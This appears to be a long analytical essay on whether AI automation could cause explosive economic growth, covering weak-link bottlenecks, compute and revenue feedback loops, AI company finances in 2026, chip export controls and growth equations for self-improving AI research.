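As evidence against explosive growth, Davidson reported a survey in which every expert gave at least a 90% chance that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. The experts saw twentieth-century growth rates but no information about earlier growth or AI, so their forecasts are weak evidence about a world with machine workers. Davidson thought explosive growth was plausible but far from certain. He also thought stagnation was plausible, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find.

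In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the institute Epoch AI, give three arguments, each resting on weaker assumptions than the one before.

The first is a quantitative version of Davidson's loop. Output is $Y = AK^{\beta}$, where capital $K$ now includes machine workers and research raises productivity $A$. Growth accelerates if $\beta$ plus the returns to research exceeds 1. The best estimate of those returns for the US economy is about 0.32, so $\beta$ must exceed 0.68. Economists usually put $\beta$ at about 1, because doubling every factory and worker should double output.

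The second argument assumes no technological progress at all. The authors calculate that the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000,$$

where $c$ is the cost of the hardware for one digital worker and $s$ is the share of output that people invest. At 2023 prices, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about \$15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough, and many countries have done that. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary a lot. If the true figure is ten times higher, $c$ is \$150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so this obstacle would shrink with time.

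The third argument is that even if automation is incomplete, a one-off rise in output will look explosive if it is large and quick enough. At an elasticity of 0.5, making 90% of tasks nearly free could raise output a hundredfold, equivalent to more than 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu then weighed nine objections, asking of each how likely it was to prevent explosive growth. Six of their verdicts are:

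| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation will slow AI | The rewards for using AI are enormous, and a lasting ban would need cooperation across the world | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | There is room for output to grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth bunches at the end | Unlikely |
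| AI will be too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research will get too hard | Adding digital workers can be enough without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past estimates show little consistent bias | Unlikely |

They were less persuaded by the objection that people will always prefer goods made by people. They suspected that those who raise it aren't taking seriously the idea of an AI that can replace human workers. On regulation, they noted that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took the technology abroad anyway, and Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s.

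Even if each obstacle to explosive growth is judged unlikely to prevent it, there can still be a considerable chance that at least one will. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against high confidence in that. Trammell and Korinek's 2020 survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, shows that economists' models allow a wide range of outcomes.

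The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues, in reply to both reports, that their results follow almost trivially from assuming that returns don't diminish as machines accumulate, and that even slightly diminishing returns would bring growth back to a finite rate. It also warns, fairly, that returns measured in today's economy may not hold in a very different one. The first criticism doesn't apply to Hanson, whose returns diminish considerably and who still gets growth of 45% a year. A more serious problem for Hanson is his elasticity of 1.

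### Why making half of production free might only double output

Economists who expect slower growth start from an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When one industry improves quickly and another hardly improves, the first industry's products get cheap and people end up spending most of their money on the second's. Televisions have become cheap, while health care and childcare take up more of household budgets.

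Suppose people spend half their income on each of two kinds of work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If the first becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to the second, its share of spending falls from 50% to about 9%. The second then accounts for 91%, so further improvement in the first hardly matters.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, they conclude that growth can stay steady even with nearly complete automation, and that the same effect in research can prevent an explosion. However, Charles Jones wrote in a later paper that their model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both ordinary production and the search for ideas.

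That later paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is the most detailed version of the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slow tasks "weak links" because they limit output as the weakest link limits a chain's strength. A machine can completely replace a person within any one task, but it is hard to substitute one task for another.

To see what this does, take an economy with 100 workers, half doing office work $O$ and half doing physical work $P$. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula for thinking and experiments becomes

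$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2O} + \dfrac{1}{2P}}.$$

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output is 1. If machines then do unlimited office work for free, the term with $O$ vanishes, leaving $Y = 2P$. Since $P$ is still 1, output only doubles to 2, even though half of production has become free.

If a fraction $s$ of all costs becomes free and the elasticity is $\sigma$, Jones and Tonetti's general formula for the increase is

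$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. At the authors' preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth if half of all labour (a third of the economy) became free and unlimited. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones puts cognitive work at half of all inputs in a summer 2026 essay and still finds a gain of only 19%. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

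The formula leaves out the people whose work the machines took over. In the example, 50 office workers are now idle. If they all retrained for physical work, $P$ would double and output would reach 4. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes this move, which is a large part of why their gains are so much bigger. In each pair below, the first number applies if the freed workers and equipment stay idle, and the second applies if all of them move to the remaining tasks.

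| Share of costs that becomes free | Output at elasticity 0.3 | Output at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 or 1.8 times | 1.5 or 2.3 times |
| One half | 1.3 or 2.7 times | 2 or 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 or 27 times | 10 or 100 times |
| 95% | 3.6 or 72 times | 20 or 400 times |

The truth is presumably between the two, since some accountants could become electricians within a few years, but an office building can't be turned into a copper mine.

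### Growth paths to 2060 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future with a model calibrated to US history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They attribute most productivity growth to moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. Without new automation after 1950, the private economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

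In the simulations, automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. When AI continues past trends, growth rises from 2.0% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether people eventually automate every task or always do 3% of them themselves.

In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (The equations no longer describe anything real at that point, but they do imply very fast growth beforehand.) These figures are from the March 2026 draft, which carries a warning that its numbers may change. In slides from May, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic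 Future*, Jones (2026) raised the three growth rates to 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%.

These dates are less certain than they look, because the fast simulation puts growth well above 4% by the early 2020s, which did not happen. The simulation is more useful for its estimate that about 40 years pass between the time machines everywhere start improving like computers and the time the last weak links disappear. If that period started in 2026, the growth explosion would come in the mid-2060s.

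Whether growth explodes at all in their central case, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, depends on a number they call $\Phi$. It is roughly

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5\% + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3\%},$$

where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. The computer industry's rate of 4% gives about 2. The whole private economy's 1.7% gives just under 1, and by this formula 1.75% would reach the threshold. Even just below it, growth in the model eventually climbs to 19% a year, although it takes a very long time to get there.

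Such small differences matter because the authors had no direct measurement of $x$. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how many had been automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people in the private economy drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The growth paths depend on ChatGPT's answers, though the general mechanism doesn't.

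### How much work remains, and how hard it is to replace

Although their forecasts differ, both sides expect explosive growth if machines can do everything and bottlenecks if they can't. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that the disagreement came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from differences over how fast AI would improve. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two sides to weak links.

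The biggest difference in the table above comes from how much work machines leave undone. Jones and Tonetti suggest several jobs that people may keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight. Replying directly to them in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. Part of his evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks on a computer, a trend he thinks will carry over to physical work. That inference is doubtful because a robot also needs hands that work reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen. But he is right that the slow forecasts depend heavily on robots arriving late.

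For a weakly superhuman machine, having a body may matter more than being slightly smarter. Suppose it can do all cognitive work but no physical work, and cognitive work is a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by between 19% and 78%, depending on how many displaced workers find other work. Spread over ten years, that adds roughly two to six percentage points to annual growth, which would be remarkable but well short of explosive. If the machine can also control cheap, capable robots, most of the weak links disappear and Hanson's accelerator starts to work.

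The elasticity of substitution is harder to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu relied on estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 and thought that only values below about a third would prevent a huge rise in output. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold. They cite a review of many studies whose mean estimate is 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. All these studies measure how easily capital replaces labour, which includes the effect of firms automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between fixed tasks must be harder still, which seems right.

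They also point to computers. Computing power has grown enormously, yet computers' share of income in the US private economy fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as an elasticity below 1 would predict. This is good evidence against Hanson's value of 1, but it comes from machines that needed people to direct them. At an elasticity of 0.75, the same free cognitive work that raised output by a fifth would more than triple it, even if all the displaced workers stayed idle.

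If the elasticity of substitution is low, a weakly superhuman machine could be very productive and its share of income could still shrink, because its services would become abundant while plumbers and land stayed scarce. This scarcity limits how much the machine can add to growth, but not how much damage it could do. In the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that breaking one link can be very damaging, and gives the example of someone hacking the financial system with an AI that is superhuman only at software.

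### How fast machines and factories can multiply

If machines took over all human work, the scarce inputs would be things like energy, land and factories. Bayesian Investor maintains that the elasticity of substitution would then stop mattering. That is true for substitution between human and machine tasks, but output would still depend on how easily machines could substitute for additional energy or land.

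Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Even if resource use rose in step with output, output could grow roughly a hundredfold. These limits would eventually stop explosive growth but probably wouldn't prevent it from starting.

How quickly people can build is a more immediate limit. China sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, while explosive growth requires 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu find it plausible that an economy could double China's peak rate with AI helping to build. But China was copying factories that already existed elsewhere, and nobody has yet built an economy of machine workers to copy. Because growth has historically sped up until it met new limits, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 40% chance that some bottleneck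 appears before growth rises tenfold, then lower that estimate because they think the known candidates are weak.

The \$15,000 for a digital worker buys only computing hardware. By their own figures, if every machine worker also needed an industrial welding robot, which cost around \$100,000, people would have to invest about 83% of output to reach 30% growth, against 20% without the robots. Many machine workers would need no robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them, but until then physical work would limit growth. Computing hardware was also scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world's entire stock in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers, fewer than the American labour force.

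If a weakly superhuman machine needed people to build its factories, growth would therefore probably be fast but not explosive for years. A company that only wanted machine researchers would need to build far less. Hardware for 10,000 of them would cost \$150 million, at \$15,000 each. Their research would still face bottlenecks, above all the computing power for experiments.

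## How income from weaker machines could pay for stronger ones

A company that wants ten thousand machine researchers has to find the money for their hardware first. If weaker machines already earn an income, that income can buy chips, and the chips can train a stronger machine that earns more. A shortage of capital would then hold AI back only while the weaker machines sold badly and investors doubted that better ones would sell. The loop has five steps, and each of them can stall:

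1. A company sells the use of an AI. Sales stall if customers get little out of it, or if a rival offers something as good for less.
2. The income, and the hope of more, attracts investors and lenders. They may lose patience before the profits arrive.
3. The company spends the money on chips, data centres, electricity and researchers. Factories and power stations take years to build, and governments or neighbours may refuse permission.
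4. The researchers use the new compute (computing power) to develop a better AI. Good ideas may get harder to find, and data or compute for experiments may run short.
5. Customers take up the better AI. If it has improved only at things they don't need, they pay no more than before.

To measure such a loop, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the strengths of its links. The strength of a link is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more compute $T$ brings a company $b$% more income, and that it always spends the same share of its income on new chips. Ignoring wear and tear,

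$$\frac{dT}{dt} = k\,T^{\,b}, \qquad \text{so the growth rate of } T \text{ is } k\,T^{\,b-1}.$$

If $b$ is above 1, growth speeds up. If $b$ is 0.5, the company's growth rate falls to a tenth of its initial value by the time it has a hundred times as much compute. If the company reinvests its income only in chips, growth will therefore slow down unless income rises faster than compute. Better algorithms, including those that AI helps to find, can offset this slowdown.

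Cunningham and colleagues point out that the income in the loop can be a single firm's revenue instead of the whole economy's output, and that the loop is already running at that level.

### Three years from 20% to 100%

Davidson built an early formal version of the loop in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured the time between the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means the change would be profitable and organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough hardware to run all the copies. At the first point, AI could add about \$10 trillion a year to a world output of about \$100 trillion, because roughly half of output goes to pay people and 20%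 of that half is a tenth of the total.

Progress between the points depends on effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \frac{\text{computation}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent}.$$

Davidson's best guess was that the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. He then simulated how fast the largest training run would grow. The inputs included the compute that human-level AI would have needed with 2020 algorithms, the pace of investment, the diminishing returns to research, and bottlenecks from tasks that AI still couldn't do. He added the pieces one at a time:

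| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller account of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeds up research and raises output | 5 |
| Inputs vary over their plausible ranges (median) | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work (median) | 3 |

Help from AI makes the biggest difference, cutting twelve years to five. AI helps directly through research and indirectly by raising output, which pays for bigger training runs.

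The passage took three years in the median simulation, but less than ten months in a tenth of them and more than twelve years in another tenth. Because the simulation left out sudden jumps and most delays in deployment, Davidson then widened the range by eye to between about four months and twenty years. He kept the median at three years.

The passage from weaker to stronger machines can be over within a year in this simulation, even without a breakthrough. Most of the very fast cases combine a small gap with a largest training run that uses only a small share of the world's chips. Suppose the gap is a factor of 30 and the largest run uses 1% of all chips. A rich enough company could raise its share to 10% without any new factories, which would cover a factor of ten. Algorithms three times better would cover the rest. A large supply of capital makes the passage fast in these cases, although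 capital is usually treated in this debate as something that slows it down.

The three years also end roughly where takeoff in the usual sense begins, when machines match human professionals at every cognitive task. Davidson guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, because algorithms were already getting twice as good about once a year and human-level AI would multiply the research effort more than tenfold. On his account, the economy has years to react while machines are still weaker than people, and much less time afterwards.

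### What has changed since 2023

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson's simple division assumed. He had it rising about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once training runs could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected put the growth of training compute at four to five times a year and the improvement in algorithms at about three times, which multiply to between 12 and 15. At that rate a gap of 10,000 takes about three and a half years to cross, even if AI gives researchers no more help than it already does. (Data on training compute since 2024 are scarce, so the recent rate could be different.)

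A more serious criticism concerns the multiplication itself. In Davidson's formula, algorithms twice as good are worth as much as twice the hardware, whatever the scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that this is wrong for AI so far, because much of the progress in algorithms has paid off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which ability is

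$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Start with both at 100, so that $C$ is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better changes nothing. Making the hardware ten times larger as well raises $C$ to a million. If reality were anything like this, good ideas would have to wait for hardware, and hardware for money, which would make capital a much stronger restraint than Davidson's formula implies.

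Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the restraint might be weaker. While hardware kept growing, researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed amount of it. If growth stopped, they might start finding such algorithms. No leading laboratory has tried holding its hardware fixed, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

A later, more general paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, studies several research sectors in which discoveries in one help research in others. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. In their model, explosive growth, meaning growth that is faster than exponential, requires the technological and economic loops together to be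 strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

An invented example shows why the links between sectors matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.6% and the yearly gain in hardware by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises the yearly gain in hardware by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%. In either sector alone, percentage growth would slow, because the yearly gain would rise more slowly than the level. But if both sectors improve by 1%, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1%, so growth in both speeds up. (Mathematically, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects must exceed 1 for growth to speed up.) Someone who studied only software or only hardware would wrongly conclude that growth was bound to slow.

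In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors. Modeled growth becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Six years would be a soft takeoff by duration, but most of the change would come near the end. Because the simulation starts with software research already fully automated, it doesn't estimate how long the present stage will last.

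Ord (2026) finds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. He also describes a neglected middle case, in which growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

### How close the whole loop is to speeding up

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the part of the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. On their figures, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with an AI that scored roughly 16 points above the one they had in early 2025. That comes to 9% a point, a little under 60% of what is required. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers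 very likely overstated the gain, but also that the gain per point is rising.

They have not yet estimated the larger loop, in which income buys more compute, but their formula allows a rough attempt. Let $b$ now be the percentage rise in income from 1% more effective compute. About a third of the cost of developing an AI goes on researchers' pay, so take compute as the other two thirds. The condition for acceleration becomes

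$$0.56 + b + \tfrac{2}{3}\,b > 1.$$

The first term is AI's contribution to its own research. The second is income spent on training compute, and the third is income spent on research compute. The sum exceeds 1 when $b$ is above about 0.26, so each doubling of effective compute must raise income by more than about 20%.

Actual income seems to have risen more than that. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold and algorithms have improved threefold. Effective compute has therefore grown about tenfold a year, and revenue has risen by about 40% each time effective compute doubled. On these numbers, the software loop is too weak to accelerate alone, but it is strong enough when combined with the income loop.

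The sum is only slightly above 1. Some revenue growth comes from more people adopting existing AI, and if that accounts for half of the growth, the sum falls to just under 1. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy as many chips as it can afford without raising their price. That may be true for one company, but if every company tries it at once, they bid up the price.

The income loop is slower as well. A new algorithm can be in use within weeks, whereas turning customers' money into compute requires ordering and manufacturing hardware and building data centers. Even a loop strong enough to accelerate can still take years to complete a few rounds.

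### What customers and investors were paying in late 2026

Until the summer of 2026, sales at the two best-known AI companies left little doubt that customers would pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from \$30 billion to \$105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. According to the paper, the two were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

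Growth then slowed. Anthropic's run rate was about \$81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports \$81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's was about \$50 billion at the end of November. That was the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. The two run rates total about \$131 billion, a quarter more than in late August. At the pace of the first eight months, the total would have doubled in about four and a half months.

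Run rates are an informal measure, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates its own. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue \$20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the reported figure from about \$70 billion to \$50 billion. A few months of such numbers are weak evidence of a lasting change, and Anthropic warns in its own filing of a possible sharp slowdown (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

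OpenAI's flattening revenue is an example of the fifth step stalling. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, attributes this largely to a disappointing new model and to customers who have not increased their spending. According to Forlini, several early testers disliked the model, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's for programming. A company's loop stalls when its customers switch to a competitor, but the industry's loop continues. A price war would be worse for the industry, because companies would earn less to reinvest even as customers got more AI.

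These sums are still small compared with the world economy. Davidson estimated in 2023 that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about half a trillion dollars a year to output, and the two companies' combined revenue is about a quarter of that. Revenue understates the value of AI, since many people would give up a chatbot only in exchange for far more than they pay for it. Revenue also measures what customers have bought, whereas Davidson's 20% refers to what AI could readily do. Low revenue could therefore mean that AI is far from his starting point, or that customers are slow to use what it can already do.

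**Investors pay in advance.** AI companies' current income covers only part of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the companies' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect. Anthropic raised \$81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of \$1.5 trillion. OpenAI was struggling to complete a \$20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target and its valuation. Forlini reports that OpenAI expected to use up \$45 billion in cash during the year and had \$130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

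Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns, with \$900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s \$900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), \$70.7 billion is due within a year of the end of September 2026, and \$451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The first year's payments equal 87% of the October run rate. Payments then average roughly \$117 billion a year through the end of 2030, more than Anthropic can pay from its current sales.

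Anthropic took in \$17 billion in the third quarter and made a net loss of \$23.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses \$895.4 Billion in Commitments, \$16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Landymore puts all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding below \$13.5 billion, so a large part of the quarterly loss must have come from items outside its ordinary operations. Those operations probably aren't losing more than a dollar on every dollar of sales.

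These commitments change the order of the loop, because the company orders the hardware before a weaker machine has earned the money for it and counts on income from the stronger machine to pay for it. While investors believe in the stronger machine, the need for capital restrains the company much less than it would if the company had only its sales income to spend. If they stop believing, the restraint could come back suddenly, and the company would still owe the payments.

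In *Russell's Teapot* (2026), published in April, the economist Servaas Storm argued that AI was in the last stage of a bubble. He pointed to cash shortages at the leading companies, a price war, strained private lenders, and rising energy costs and interest rates. He added that the boom would fail even without these problems, because productivity gains would disappoint. OpenAI's autumn fits parts of this account, but Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's revenue run rate has grown several times over since the start of the year, and investors have just bought \$81 billion of its shares. The revenue is the better evidence against Storm, because a bubble would also produce large share sales.

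Even willing investors have limited money. If Anthropic's \$70.7 billion bill tripled every year, it would reach \$5.7 trillion after four years and about half of today's world output after six. Cheaper chips would postpone the problem, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster, which depends on how much work machines can take over.

### Chips, electricity and permission

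Money can buy more compute only as fast as people can make chips and connect them to electricity, but so far that limit has been high. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which doubles it about every seven months. Even if the largest training runs stopped taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips, this growth and the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms would together cross Davidson's gap of 10,000 in about four years.

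Shortages of electricity and building sites could lower it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years the cancelled projects were worth \$85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has agreed to spend, so cancellations have probably moved and delayed construction more than they have reduced it. They could matter more later, because each doubling of capacity requires building as much as already exists, and developers use the easiest sites first.

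Export controls offer a more direct test of whether hardware limits progress. Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers and publish strong AI systems, but the United States restricts their access to the best chips. Many got round this by renting American-designed Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

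Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of compute that nothing can replace, a doubled interval implies that Moonshot would lose half its compute. If it would lose more than half, its researchers must expect to make up part of the shortage with better algorithms. In both cases, they don't expect talent and money to be enough to keep Moonshot's current pace.

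This forecast comes from inside one company, and the rule is too new to have shown any effect. American companies are also trying to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the output of American AI, which could cause some of the same delay. Moonshot's release dates in 2027 will be better evidence.

If the forecast is right, a laboratory cut off from many of the best chips would still improve its AI, at perhaps half the speed. An American company that already owned a large stock of chips would be in a different position if it lost its investors. It could keep its machines running and put more of them to work on research. Without new hardware, its progress would depend on how much the AI could improve its own software.

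## The mathematics of AI that improves AI

Suppose a laboratory's AI does the research and the laboratory will get no more chips. Whether progress then speeds up or peters out depends partly on arithmetic. In 1998, people argued about a version of this question that concerned hardware.

Yudkowsky had put it in an essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, which Hanson quoted to the e-mail list as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. Computers were doubling in speed every couple of years, with people doing the work. Now let computers as able as people take over. They spend two years on the next doubling. After that they run twice as fast, so another two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

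$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

In this model, computing power becomes infinite after four years. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already modelled the same speed-up in 1985.

Hanson argued that if the doubling time depended on how much thinking humanity did, computers should have improved faster as the population grew. But humanity had tripled since 1930, and the doubling times had not shortened to match. He believed the historical record fit the idea no better if only people working on hardware were counted, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

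Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument for it. He agreed that "Recursive Moore's Law" was an implausible scenario, because there was no guarantee that the doublings would continue forever or that each one would take AIs as long as it took people. He still called it pessimistic, because the machines in it get faster without getting better at thinking.

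Damien Sullivan pointed out that a loop of this kind already existed, because engineers used each chip to design the next. He didn't see why such a loop would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential."

### The growth equation

Sullivan's question has an exact form. Let $A$ measure how good AI software is, for example by how much useful thinking it gets out of each chip. Economists usually write its progress as

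$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\,r},$$

where $k$ sets the overall pace and $r$, the returns to research, sets how strongly better AI speeds up further work on AI. (This $r$ has nothing to do with the market return in Hanson's investment model.) If $r$ is below 1, software keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and $A$ reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote.

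Doubling times show the difference best. When $A$ doubles, the yearly gain grows by a factor of $2^r$, but the next doubling needs twice the gain, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 | never |
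| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | half as long | 2.0 | 2 |

Yudkowsky's series is the last row, with two years in place of one month.

Much of the literature treats $r = 1$ as the main dividing line. That is right mathematically, but the line matters less to people living through the process, and the starting pace matters at least as much as $r$ does. At $r = 0.8$ there is no explosion in the technical sense, yet if the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold gain would take only 20 months. That would leave very little time for factories or laws to adjust. If the first doubling took a year, the same gain would take 20 years at $r = 0.8$ and about six at $r = 1.2$.

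As Ord explains, the claim is only that the curve may fit well over a large range of abilities before something stops it, not that the infinite values will be reached.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

To find out what determines $r$, researchers borrow a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only about 62%, because some of them try the same things or wait for each other. The exponent $\beta$ accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the same team's percentage growth rate falls to 71% of its former level once $A$ has doubled.

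With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model slows down. AI changes that by supplying the researchers. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of compute $C$, then software twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

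Each time software doubles, the extra researchers raise the growth rate by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ and the harder problems lower it by a factor of $2^{\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The figures of 0.7 and 0.5 in the examples would give an $r$ of 1.2.

$A$ here is efficiency, so its growth multiplies the number of AI researchers, not their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent. The equation describes a fast-growing supply of weakly superhuman machines. That growth does not by itself produce a strongly superhuman machine, though a very large workforce might invent one.

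*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which act like an increase in the number of automated researchers, from capability gains, which extend the range of research tasks AI can do. Capability gains are harder to quantify, and according to the paper, researchers have no agreed way to measure them.

### What the record of software research suggests

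The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier. If research effort and $A$ both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation balances only when $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of $A$. So

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

Many papers also call this ratio $r$. The ratio and the exponent pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they differ.

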